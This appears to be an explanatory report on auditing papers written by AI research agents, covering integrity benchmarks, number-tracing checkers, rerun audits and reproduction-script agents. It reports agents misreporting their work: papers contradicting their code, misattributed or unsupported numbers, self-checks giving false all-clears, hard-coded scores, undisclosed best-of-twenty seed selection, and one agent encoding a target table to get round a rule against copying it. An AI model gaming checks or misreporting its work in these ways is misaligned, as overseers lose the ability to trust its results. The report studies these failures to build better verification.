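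Each agent started with the original paper, code and data, and had to submit a follow-up paper with its own code and execution logs. It had no time limit, and for six of the problems it had eight high-end graphics processors. Whenever an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and asked it to review its work, for up to five rounds or until it judged the submission complete.

An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, then graded each submission at three gates:

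- Integrity: the paper gives a true account of the work. For example, every reported number must trace to a log, and the method in the paper must match the code.
- Completeness: the paper and all the required files are there.
- Sufficiency: the results meet the scientist's conditions.

A submission has to pass every question at a gate to get through it. The judge graded each submission four times, and a question counted as passed only if the judge passed it at least three times.

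### One complete paper out of 135

None of the 135 submissions passed all three gates, and 114 failed the integrity gate. Only one submission, a paper by GPT-6-Astra, was complete, and it also passed the integrity gate. No submission met all of its scientist's conditions.

The running times in the table come from *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyzed the files the benchmark team released.

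| Agent | Passed integrity (of 15) | Integrity questions passed | Median hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 98% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 89% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 5.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 65% | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 7.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0 | 57% | 5.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54% | 13.9 |

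The agents ran for 1,943 hours in total, or about 14 hours per paper. Grading took 63 hours, or just under half an hour per paper. Human review at roughly the EuroSys rate, three eight-hour reviews per paper, would have taken 3,240 hours.

Papers from longer runs were not more likely to pass on integrity. The median run took 2.3 hours for papers that passed and 9.2 hours for those that failed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this association disappears once they account for the agent and the problem, so it mostly reflects slower agents failing more often.

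Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity failures into overlapping groups. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper described work that the agent had not done. Only two submissions presented hard-coded results as computed ones.

Inadequate files or records were even more common, affecting 128 of the 135 submissions, although the instructions had listed what was required. The required records included a dated plan written before the evaluation, training logs for each seed, and notes on what the agent had tried. An agent can't honestly write such a plan after seeing its results, so an artifact standard has to require one before the work begins.

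Requiring a perfect score explains only some of the failures. If papers had to satisfy only 90% of the integrity questions, 31 would pass instead of 21, all of them by the same three agents. Some conditions may also have been impossible to meet. In one run, Claude Fable 5 repeatedly confirmed that the data for a required calibration was missing from its workspace, and the instructions forbade it to generate a replacement.

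### The check that counted 41 of 41

To find out why the papers fell short, Lee and colleagues examined the step-by-step records of 64 runs by seven of the agents. The sample did not include GPT-6-Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. An AI system labeled three kinds of behavior in the records, and three researchers then reviewed every label.

In 58 of the 64 runs, the agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. GPT-5.6-Sol did this in six of its 12 runs, and the other six agents did it in all 52 of theirs. In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but wrote about the shortfall instead of fixing it. In 21 runs, it reduced the required work without permission.

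A run by Claude Fable 5 shows how a false all-clear can come about. The agent was working on a quantum algorithm that uses a mathematical function called a kernel:

1. The agent planned to test four families of kernels at two values of a setting called n_k, 6 and 7.
2. Its launch script listed the four families only at n_k = 7, so the four experiments at n_k = 6 never started.
3. At step 1,214, the agent wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished. The program imported its list of experiments from the launch script.
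4. More than 1,400 steps later, the agent ran this program again. It counted 41 results for 41 listed experiments and no missing outputs, and the agent reported that no experiments were outstanding.

The count was correct, but the list was incomplete. A list built from the agent's plan would have had 45 entries, and the program would have found four missing. The researchers saw no sign that the agent had decided to drop the four experiments. It seems to have left them out by accident, and its check then left them out too.

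Other checks failed for similar reasons. GLM-5.3 needed to compute 1/(1 − R²), which measures how much the variables in a regression overlap. Its code computed 1/R² instead, but its self-review listed the correct formula and marked it as passed. With R² = 0.9, the code would give 1.1 instead of 10. Claude Opus 4.8 searched a finished paper for broken references and found none, because the program that extracts text from the paper wasn't installed. It later noticed this, searched again with another tool and found six.

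Agents catch some of their own errors. In the first laboratory of the 936-agent experiment, Maier reports, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) covers ten agents working on command-line tasks. On average, they checked more than 99% of their finished attempts, and when a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time. But many wrong attempts passed the checks, so an agent's report that its work is wrong is better evidence than its report that the work is right. The agents repaired only 49% of the errors they correctly detected.

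A check that finds no problems is especially weak evidence when the agent also chooses what to check against. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes an agent that had to test a hardware design for a console without a reference. The agent wrote its own software model, compared frame 60 of the model with frame 40 of the hardware output, found no differences and took this as proof that the two matched exactly.

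Agents also misreport how much they have checked. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) finds that the most common kind of false success claim overstated how complete the work was. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong branch of the project.

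An artifact standard should take its list of required runs from the claim itself or from a plan the agent can no longer change. Someone other than the agent should also write the check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a verification report should state what the agent checked and where, separately from how confident it is. If Claude Fable 5 had reported "41 of 41 experiments in the launch script" instead of "41 of 41", a reader would have known to compare the script with the plan.

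### Real numbers in the wrong place

To test whether the 114 failures meant that agents usually invent their results, Alfaqeeh and colleagues sorted the judge's verdicts and then traced individual numbers by hand.

The judge issued 2,376 verdicts on integrity questions. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the code matched the paper, 38% of the checks on whether numbers traced to the records, and only 1% of the checks for hard-coded results. A typical failure was a paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

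The researchers then labeled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. People could trace 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to another run, metric or model, and six did not appear in the files for any result.

Numbers that were easy to verify were overrepresented in the sample. After the researchers weighted it to match the papers as a whole, misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones. They give these examples:

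| What the paper reported | Where the number appeared in the files |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | The standard deviation of a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | The result of the baseline |
| An average error over three seeds | The result of a single seed |
| A 1.57-fold increase in quantum operations | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |

The last example points to a weakness in the 81% figure. The agent probably didn't copy 1.57 from a timer, so the match looks like a coincidence and nobody knows where the number came from. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered the numbers in the papers, 88% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the agents' files, so an invented number would often look misattributed rather than absent.

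"Into the Unknown" reports only a few unrelated matches among the labeled numbers, and a baseline's 0.9992 appearing under the new method's name is unlikely to be a coincidence. Misattribution is clearly common, but its exact share is uncertain. The six missing numbers were not necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated a number without saving it or quoted it from earlier literature.

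The hand-labeled sample also leaves out whole numbers, because most of them are counts or years. It would therefore omit a false statement that the agent ran ten seeds. This makes the 81% figure weak evidence about the 68 submissions whose papers described work that never happened.

The remedy depends on whether a number was misattributed or invented. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert numbers into a paper directly from labeled result files instead of retyping them.

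### Why searching the files is not enough

The obvious automatic test is to search the agent's files for each reported number. In the two labeled samples, 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers passed this test. That result partly follows from the definitions, since a number counts as misattributed only if it appears in the files. The altered numbers are better evidence because they were deliberately made wrong, and 88% of them passed.

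There are so many matches because only 10,000 four-decimal values exist from 0.0000 to 0.9999, and a long series of experiments can easily leave 20,000 such numbers in an agent's files. If spread at random, these numbers would cover about 1 − e^(−20,000/10,000), or 86%, of the possible values. Real results also cluster, so a plausible invented number is even more likely to match one in the files.

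An agent can also pass the search easily by saving more intermediate results, which makes any given number more likely to turn up.

### Tracing a number to its run

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also looks at the words around each number. It follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same files.

The checker extracts the numbers from the paper, except whole numbers and numbers with one significant digit. For each number, it collects the words in the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption. It then lists every number in the agent's result files together with its label, file path and other identifying words. It skips code and prose, because finding a number in the agent's own notes is not evidence that an experiment produced it.

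The checker then takes four steps.

**Value match.** Let v be the number in the paper, d its number of decimal places, and u a number in the files. The two match if

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10^(−d)

This allows for rounding. For a percentage, the checker also tries 100 × u, so 8.04% matches 0.0804. It sets aside matches in large blocks of raw data, such as tables with more than 200 rows, because a paper's summary figures rarely come from them.

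**Context score.** Let C be the set of words around the number in the paper and E the set of words attached to the matching entry. The score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator is the number of words the two sets share, and |C ∪ E| is the number of different words in the two sets combined. Suppose C has nine words and E has five. If they share four, there are ten different words and the score is 4 / (√10 × √9) = 0.42. If they share only one, there are 13 different words and the score is 1 / (√13 × √9) = 0.09. When several entries match, the checker uses the highest score.

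**Decoy test.** The checker repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, which it gets by moving the last digit up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. For 0.8749, the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. If n of them score at least as high as the real number, then

p = (1 + n) / (1 + 10)

With n = 0, p is 0.09. A single decoy that ties with the real number raises p to 0.18.

**Verdict.** The checker certifies the number if s is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. If nothing matches outside the raw data, it labels the number "untraced". All other numbers are "unattributed", meaning the value exists but the checker can't tie it to the right result.

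In one paper, an agent reported that an entropy, a measure of disorder, rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched. The better one was labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and had the value 0.87487. The difference of 0.00003 is within the rounding limit of 0.00005. The entry's context score was 0.38, higher than any decoy's, so the checker certified the number.

In another paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. This value matched 24 entries, so a plain search would have accepted it. The best match was a training setting that scored 0.11, just below the limit, so the checker left the number unattributed. The human labelers agreed with both verdicts.

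### What certification does and does not establish

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labeled results, and people had traced 78 of those 85 (92%) to the right source. The researchers fixed the limits for s and p before labeling any results, so they did not tune the limits to get this figure. In the submissions they set aside for a final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

The checker's two main parts, the context score and the decoy test, guard against different errors. The context score provides most of the protection against misattribution. Without the decoy test, the checker was just as precise on the labeled numbers and found more of the traceable ones, but it certified 18.9% of deliberately altered numbers, compared with 1.3% with the test. The decoy test therefore matters most if an agent invents numbers.

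At this level of precision, the checker would certify only about a third of the numbers that people can trace in a typical paper. Some misses occur when a sentence reports several numbers, because the words describing the other numbers lower the score. Other misses occur in tables of similar results, where the decoys match as well as the real value.

A result can therefore be sound even if the checker did not certify it. Of the 126 labeled results that the checker did not certify, people could trace 80. Rejecting all 126 would discard 80 sound numbers to catch 46 unsupported ones. In the final test sample, about 34% of all results were unsupported after weighting, compared with 43% of the uncertified ones. Lack of certification is only weak evidence against a claim, as is a failed rerun of human-written code.

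A language model can help with the uncertified numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same excerpts the human labelers saw. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, whereas the checker accepted seven of the unsupported ones. Of the 129 results not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable.

The researchers also ran the checker on 99 full submissions. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven agents' papers. The figure for GPT-6-Astra comes from only four papers, partly because some submissions were too large to process.

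Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90% of the judge's integrity questions, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge asks only two or three questions per paper about where numbers come from, so it mostly covers the headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the agent reports these correctly but is less careful with other numbers. Under an artifact standard, a verdict on the headline result should not be taken to cover the paper's other numbers.

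A certified number can be wrong even when it matches its source. Claude Opus 4.8 had to reproduce nine wave frequencies, each with a relative error of at most 5%. It reported a maximum error of 1.73%, and its own check confirmed that this number matched the log. But the code had divided every error by the largest frequency, 0.983, instead of by the frequency being tested. The middle frequency should have been 0.25 and came out as 0.234, an error of 6.4%, above the 5% limit.

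An agent could also save an invented number under a descriptive label, and the checker would probably certify it, because it reads files but doesn't run anything. To rule this out, an evaluator has to delete the saved results and regenerate them.

### A second judge passes twice as many papers

The count of 114 failures depends on GPT-6-Astra's judgment, which is a concern because GPT-6-Astra was also the best-performing agent. Lee and colleagues compared its grades with the opinions of scientists who had read some of the papers. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether the papers had met their goals, and the judge's verdicts agreed with all 41. But this comparison can reveal only faults the judge missed, not faults it reported wrongly. Lee and colleagues also didn't ask the scientists to check the papers against the logs, which is the main task at the integrity gate.

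Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and questions. GPT-6-Astra had passed six of them on integrity. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12, including seven that GPT-6-Astra had failed, and failed one that GPT-6-Astra had passed. Although the 30 were not a random sample, at those rates Claude Opus 5.5 would pass about 50 of the full 135, compared with GPT-6-Astra's 21, so most papers would fail under either judge.

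The two judges gave the same answer to 81% of the integrity questions, but they would have agreed on about 70% by chance because both marked most questions as passed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.38, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two LLM judges reached 0.94 in *SciIntBench* (2026), but they only had to decide whether a single model response respected the norms of research integrity. Comparing a long paper with thousands of files leaves far more room for disagreement.

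Favoritism does not seem to explain why OpenAI's agents ranked highest. The judge from Anthropic also found the fewest faults in OpenAI's papers, and the checker, which uses no language model, certified the largest share of the numbers in those papers. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient toward Anthropic's agents, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

Nobody has settled which judge was right on the disputed questions. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott could measure how many errors automated checkers catch because they knew which errors their test papers contained, but the errors in a new finding aren't known in advance.

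Disagreements like these matter more under a strict pass-or-fail rule. The integrity gate had about 18 questions per paper, and failing any one of them failed the paper. If a judge wrongly failed each question 2% of the time, independently of the others, a completely honest paper would pass with probability 0.98^18, or about 70%. At a 5% error rate, that would drop to about 40%.

Judges also sometimes changed their verdict on a paper when they graded it again. Lee and colleagues had each judge grade 52 submissions four times. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same answer all four times to 93% of the integrity questions, compared with 88% for GPT-6-Astra. But its verdict on the whole gate stayed the same for only 69% of the papers, compared with 87% for GPT-6-Astra. The answers it changed were more often on questions that decided whether a paper passed.

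An artifact standard can limit this problem by judging each claim separately, so that one doubtful answer doesn't fail the whole paper. It can also require the judge to name the mismatch behind a rejection, such as 320 rounds of training in the log and 400 in the paper, which a person can confirm in minutes. A second judge is also getting cheaper. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report that the lowest price for catching half of the errors in their test papers fell about 90-fold in a year. The two judges disagreed on the integrity verdict for eight of the 30 papers, so a person who reviewed only the disagreements would read about a quarter of the papers.

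## Agent papers audited by reading the files and by running them

An evaluator can judge an agent's paper from its text alone, read the code and logs behind it, or run the code. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared reviewers' assessments of agents' papers with and without access to the files.

The three agents were Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.6; Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4; and Kimi Code, running Moonshot AI's K2.5. All three models are now several versions old. Each agent wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, coming up with the idea and running the experiments for each one. This produced 117 papers, at about $9 each.

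### Scores with the files closed and open

The first reviewer was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated tool that is given only the manuscript. It scores papers from 0 to 10 on the scale of ICLR, another large machine learning conference. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, just above the 5.42 average for a weighted sample of human submissions. The three agents then reviewed all 117 papers with read-only access to the code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files by hand, which produced the percentages in the table.

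| Agent | Score, text only | Score, files open | Paper contradicts files | Fake references | Underpowered | Departs from plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% | 18% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% | 21% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% | 33% |

The percentages are shares of each agent's 39 papers, and they depend on broad definitions:

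- A paper contradicts its files if a reported number differs from the saved results or logs, if the code lacks a component the paper describes, or if a setting in the text differs from the one in the code.
- A reference is fake if the cited work doesn't exist, if its authors are invented, or if its bibliographic details are wrong.
- A paper is underpowered if its experiments are too limited for its question, for example because the agent used one small dataset or a single random seed.
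- A paper departs from its plan if the agent left out something it had planned, such as a comparison with an older method.

Zhang and colleagues classify the first two as "fabricated results", but a mistyped learning rate or a wrong publication year would also count. So the 77% is not the share of Kimi Code's papers with invented results. The same caution applies to a widely quoted figure from MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of 201 open-ended machine learning tasks, which found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases.

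The drop in scores is hard to interpret because the reviewers changed when the files were opened. Kimi Code was lenient. Even with the files open, it gave the three agents' papers averages of 6.2, 5.7 and 5.0, all higher than their text-only scores. Codex was much harsher, with averages of 2.9, 3.9 and 1.9. Neither reviewed the manuscripts without the files, so the study can't show how much of the drop came from what the files contained.

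Access to the files doesn't guarantee that an AI reviewer will use them well, either. One of Claude Code's papers, on how compilers optimize programs, reports tests on 87 benchmark programs, but the human inspectors noticed that its files support only 20. The AI reviewers had the same files and gave the paper 5.33, only slightly less than the 5.60 it got on its text alone.

A paper by Kimi Code on DU-VPT, a method for adapting an image-recognition model to new conditions, shows why running the code isn't enough. The agent wrote benchmark scores into the code beforehand, and the code produces the "result" of each run by drawing random numbers around those scores. An evaluator who ran the code without reading it would get values close to the published ones and could miss that no model had produced them.

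### ReAgent: 33 repositories that matched and eight that shouldn't count

ReAgent, the auditing system in *Beyond the Text*, both reads an agent paper's files and runs them. Its developers tested it on the output of AutoSOTA, an automated research system that tries to improve on published machine learning models. AutoSOTA's creators have released 188 repositories, each with an agent-written report, code and results.

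Almost half of them could not be assessed because a dataset or trained model was unavailable (79 cases), the repository had no source code (ten), or there was no report (three). The researchers classed these 92 as unverifiable rather than inconsistent. Under an artifact standard, all their claims would count as unsupported, and nobody would need to run anything to determine that. The remaining 96 may be better than average, since their files were complete enough to test.

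ReAgent starts with a static check, which means that it reads the code without running it:

1. It extracts each claim from the report and records the dataset, the measure, the settings and the reported result.
2. It goes through the instructions, configuration files and main scripts, and then the parts of the code that bear on the claim.
3. It matches the claim to the code and looks for discrepancies. The code may use a different algorithm, define a component but never call it, or let the test answers leak into training.
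4. For claims that need a run, it writes down what to run and what output to expect.

The dynamic check runs the experiments. One AI agent plans each run and a second carries it out. The second agent may correct a file path or install a library, but it may not change the method. The check then labels each claim as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced.

To learn the right answers, the researchers also audited all 96 repositories themselves. Claude models suggested possible faults, and three of the researchers verified them. The audit gave these counts, with the second row worked out from the totals:

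| | No static fault | Static fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported numbers regenerated | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| Not regenerated | 43 | 20 | 63 |
| Total | 68 | 28 | 96 |

Eight of the 33 repositories that regenerated their numbers (24%) had code that didn't support the report's account of the work, compared with 32% of those that failed to regenerate them. With so few repositories, that difference could easily be chance. A successful rerun was therefore hardly any evidence that the code matched the report.

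The most common fault found by reading the files was an algorithm that differed substantially from the one described, which occurred in ten repositories. Seven had leaks from the test data. Only one had hard-coded results, so a rule aimed mainly at faked output would have missed most of the problems.

One report attributes an improvement to the wrong technique. It concerns IHDP, a standard dataset for testing methods that estimate how much a treatment helps each person. According to the report, the error fell 16%, from 0.1829 to 0.1539, after the agent added "propensity features" and combined several models. A propensity is the estimated probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment. But the evaluation code used an approach based on an S-learner, a single model that takes the treatment as one of its inputs. An S-learner estimates the effect on a person as the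 difference between the predicted outcomes with and without the treatment.

The repository runs, so an evaluator could get 0.1539 and consider the claim confirmed, but the result would be evidence about the S-learner approach. A researcher who added propensities to another model because of this report would be relying on an experiment that nobody had done. *Beyond the Text* doesn't specify whether this repository is one of the eight.

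In another case, the code matched the description but the numbers didn't. The report gives a PSNR (a measure of how closely an image matches a reference) of 32.24, but ReAgent got 30.66. ReAgent could run only the final evaluation, because the earlier steps needed a checkpoint, a file that stores a trained model. The checkpoint file in the repository had the right name, `PFCNet.pth`, but it contained a web page. ReAgent marked the claim as blocked rather than mismatched.

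That distinction matters for an artifact standard because neither of two simple checks would have identified the problem. A check for missing files would have passed this repository, since it contained a file with the right name. A comparison of the two numbers would have suggested that the report was wrong, when the claim was actually untested. Its author could fix the problem by uploading the right file.

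### How often the auditor was wrong

ReAgent gave each of the 96 repositories two verdicts, one from reading the files and one from running them. Both verdicts matched the human audit for 68 repositories (71%).

ReAgent misjudged the code in 21 repositories and the runs in nine. The published rates imply that its 21 errors on code consisted of five faulty repositories it missed and 16 sound ones it flagged. It flagged 39 in total, so about two in five of its flags were wrong. An auditor that never flagged anything would have been right about 71% of the repositories, compared with ReAgent's 78%, but would have found none of the faulty ones.

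ReAgent caught seven of the eight repositories that regenerated their numbers despite a static fault. It works better for choosing which repositories a person should check than for deciding which are faulty. A person who examined only the 39 repositories it flagged would find 23 of the 28 faulty ones and could clear the 16 flagged by mistake.

Other auditors did worse. Codex, using the same language model and materials, got both verdicts right for 35%. A third system, designed to find flaws in automated research, flagged 94 of the 96.

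Codex made one of its mistakes by running a simplified version of an experiment to save computing time. According to one report, a detection score on the Anchorage dataset had risen from 99.31 to 99.42 after 12 rounds of optimization. Codex concluded from its simplified run that nobody could verify the improvement. ReAgent ran the full version and got 99.42. Its run confirms the final score but doesn't show that the 0.11-point gain is real, because a slightly higher score can turn up by luck over 12 rounds.

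### The best of twenty runs

Luck of this kind can account for most of an agent's apparent progress. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Owen, InnovationEval, in which agents carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. When Owen removed the selection that the task didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

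Suppose, for example, that the standard method scores 70.0 on a benchmark and that an agent's new method makes no difference, so its true average is also 70.0. Individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is a realistic amount of noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports standard deviations above 1.5 points in repeated runs of the same agents on the same programming benchmark.

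If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of 20 runs will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

70.0 + 1.87 × 1.5 = 72.8

A single run has about a 9% chance of beating 70.0 by two points or more. The chance that at least one of 20 runs does so is 1 − 0.91^20, or about 85%.

| Runs | Average score of the best run | Chance of an apparent gain of at least 2 points |
|---|---|---|
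| 1 | 70.0 | 9% |
| 5 | 71.7 | 38% |
| 20 | 72.8 | 85% |
| 100 | 73.8 | over 99% |

The agent now submits a script with the winning seed. An evaluator runs it on a fresh machine and gets 72.8 again, because the seed fixes the random choices that made the run lucky. Graphics processors add a little randomness even with the same seed, but Prime Intellect, an AI company, reports that this is much smaller than the variation between seeds. The code and the number are real and the trace leads to the right run, so the claim would pass every check on where the number came from.

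Picking the best run separately for each dataset, as the agents in InnovationEval did, inflates the reported gain more than picking one run for all of them. With five datasets, the expected false gain stays at 2.8 points on average if the agent can choose a different run for each. It falls to about 1.3 points if the agent must choose one run and report its average over all five, because good and bad luck partly cancel.

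An agent can produce a misleading result without intending to deceive. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes agents that find a helpful change in the first hour and often spend the rest of their time adjusting seeds and learning rates around it. Choosing among analyses has the same effect as choosing among runs. In a simulation for *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents looked for effects that did not exist. Claude Sonnet reported statistically significant results 74% of the time and the stronger Claude Opus 54% of the time, compared with about 5% for a valid test at the usual threshold. The behavior depended on the model and the task, and in another part of the study the agents also considered which choices were sensible.

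Some agents handle noise well. Prime Intellect had agents compete to speed up language model training and gave them a noise estimate that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of trusting the estimate, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results.

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which presents a research agent for spacecraft control, offers a remedy. The system first measures the noise, or how much results vary between seeds. It then repeats the agent's best run with new seeds and reports the average of the repeats instead of the original score. The improvement counts only if this average beats the baseline by at least twice the noise.

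In the example, five new seeds would average around 70.0, with a standard error of 0.67. The submitted 72.8 is about four standard errors above that, so the false gain would be obvious. An artifact standard could provide this protection with little extra work by letting the evaluator choose the seeds for part of the rerun. It should also require a log of every run, stored where the agent can't delete the records of the other 19.

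### One script for every result, and two rejections

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on the questions of two unpublished papers. The agents came close to meeting an artifact standard, supplying the code behind their results and a single script to reproduce all of them. Kirgis and colleagues don't report running the script, but they read the agents' code and logs and found no sign of hidden or misrepresented experiments. Seven of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had predicted selective reporting. Helper agents invented or misstated a result five times, and the main agent caught the error each time.

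The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. A successful run of the script would not have settled their objections.

For the paper that scored 1, the agent had to build a warning system for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Such a model can lose accuracy unnoticed when new data differs from the examples it was given, and the system had to detect this using the model's internal signals. The agent tried several signals, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that such signals don't help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, summarized the reasoning as "these 4 things i tried didn't work so it's not possible".

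The agent recommended a simpler detector instead. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones. A rerun would presumably reproduce both scores, but the detector would still be weak on real changes. Nguyen also pointed out that the detector was either identical to an earlier method or a small part of another one.

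One of his complaints, however, can be checked by reading the code. The main text and the appendix gave different rules for when the detector raises an alarm, and the code would show which rule the agent had used.

In the other paper, the agent tried to give language models traits such as cheerfulness or formality by changing their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It trained a model on text typical of a trait and measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called this measure "weak and potentially circular". A model that had merely picked up the word "wonderful" from cheerful training text could score as more cheerful, and every rerun would give the same count.

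Africa also objected that the five main traits seemed hand-picked. He noted that the results didn't extend to ten traits when the agent expanded the list. Finding this out required a different experiment rather than a rerun of the old one.

### Drummond's objection

Chris Drummond, a machine learning researcher, made a more general version of this argument long before research agents existed. When workshop participants proposed that authors should submit everything needed to regenerate their results, Drummond (2009) replied in *Replicability is not Reproducibility* that this would take a lot of work and achieve little. He used the two words in the opposite sense to ACM's current definitions, so in the terms used here, he was arguing that reproduction is a poor substitute for replication.

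His main example is the speed of light. In the 1670s, Ole Rømer noticed that the timing of the eclipses of Io, one of Jupiter's moons, depended on where the Earth was in its orbit. He proposed that light takes time to travel the extra distance. Many astronomers preferred other explanations, such as irregular motion of Jupiter's moons. In 1729, James Bradley convinced most of them with an entirely different kind of evidence, small shifts in the apparent positions of stars.

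Timing Io again with Rømer's own telescope would not have settled the dispute, because an irregular orbit would have produced the same timings. An irregular orbit could not explain Bradley's observations, which had nothing to do with Jupiter. Drummond concludes that a second experiment is more powerful the more it differs from the first. Rerunning the same code on the same data is therefore the weakest test, because it changes nothing about the experiment.

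He thought it had one use, as a check for fraud. But he didn't think fraud was common enough in machine learning to justify the effort, and he feared such checks would breed distrust. He also doubted that reviewers would study the scripts carefully, and thought that merely regenerating the tables would do little to validate a paper.

The audits support his main point. In eight of AutoSOTA's repositories, the code regenerated the numbers but didn't support the report, and rerunning an experiment with the same lucky seed will reproduce a gain that isn't real. Changing the experiment exposes problems that repeating it can't. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents improved a program using one year's data, and the gains shrank by two thirds on data from a later year, a drop that a rerun on the original data would not have shown.

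His view of fraud fits agents less well. He asked whether anyone needs to check that an experimenter "actually" carried out the experiment as reported. Agents do need that check, whether or not the word "fraud" applies to them. Going by the percentages above, 44 of the 117 papers by Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code contradicted their own files, and the code for DU-VPT never ran the experiment. Distrust between colleagues is also not much of a concern when the author is a program.

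Providing scripts also takes authors less work now, since an agent can write a script for all its results as part of the job. Drummond's doubt about reviewers having to study the scripts is weaker now that software can do a first reading, but ReAgent raised 16 false alarms, so people still have to confirm what the software finds.

Working code makes an experiment much easier to change, although Drummond also treats repeating an experiment and changing it as competing options. An evaluator who has the agent's script can replace the seed, swap in a later year's data or try a different word list by editing a few lines. These tests reuse the agent's code, so they will miss some bugs that an independent replication would find. But they take hours instead of months, and nobody can run them from the text alone.

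Even a full replication has limits. Nguyen had worked on the TabPFN problem himself, and he wrote in his review that in his experience the internal signals the agent tried "don't work". The agent's negative results therefore had independent support of the kind Drummond wanted. Nguyen still rejected the paper, because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that every other signal would fail.

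## Artisan: agents that write reproduction scripts, and the shortcuts they take

An evaluator with a working script can rerun an experiment or change it, but authors seldom supply a script for each result. In Baek and Pradel's benchmark, a single command could regenerate only six of the 60 tables. The rest needed longer scripts, which often had to reformat output or repair old code. Their AI agent, Artisan, writes such scripts. While developing it, Baek and Pradel also found that agents readily copy published numbers instead of computing them.

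### A script instead of a verdict

Artisan gets a paper, one table from it and a link to the artifact, and has to write a script that regenerates the table. The script may call the authors' code, fix it or replace parts of it, but it must run without the agent.

Earlier systems gave either a reproducibility rating or the numbers that the agent had obtained. A reader given a rating of 3 out of 4 has to trust it or read through the agent's whole session. With a script, they can read the commands and run them on another computer. A script also makes failures easier to interpret, because a crash shows which step went wrong, whereas a verdict of "not reproducible" could mean that the artifact is broken or that the agent gave up.

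### Hiding the answer

An agent that can see the target numbers can write a script that prints them instead of computing them. During development, one agent had the full table and instructions not to put the table's text in the script, but it stored the table in encoded form and had the script decode it. Baek and Pradel now replace the digits with question marks before the agent sees the table. A count of 15 becomes "??", so the agent knows the layout and the number of digits but not the value.

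When the agent submits a script, a program called the output judge runs it in a fresh container, an isolated environment with nothing left over from the agent's session. If the script crashes, the agent gets the error message. If the script runs but gets some numbers wrong, the judge shows only the cells that match. In one example, a script correctly counted 7,799,929 resolved calls but found 168,482 unresolved ones instead of 260,249. The feedback showed the first number and replaced the second with "???,???".

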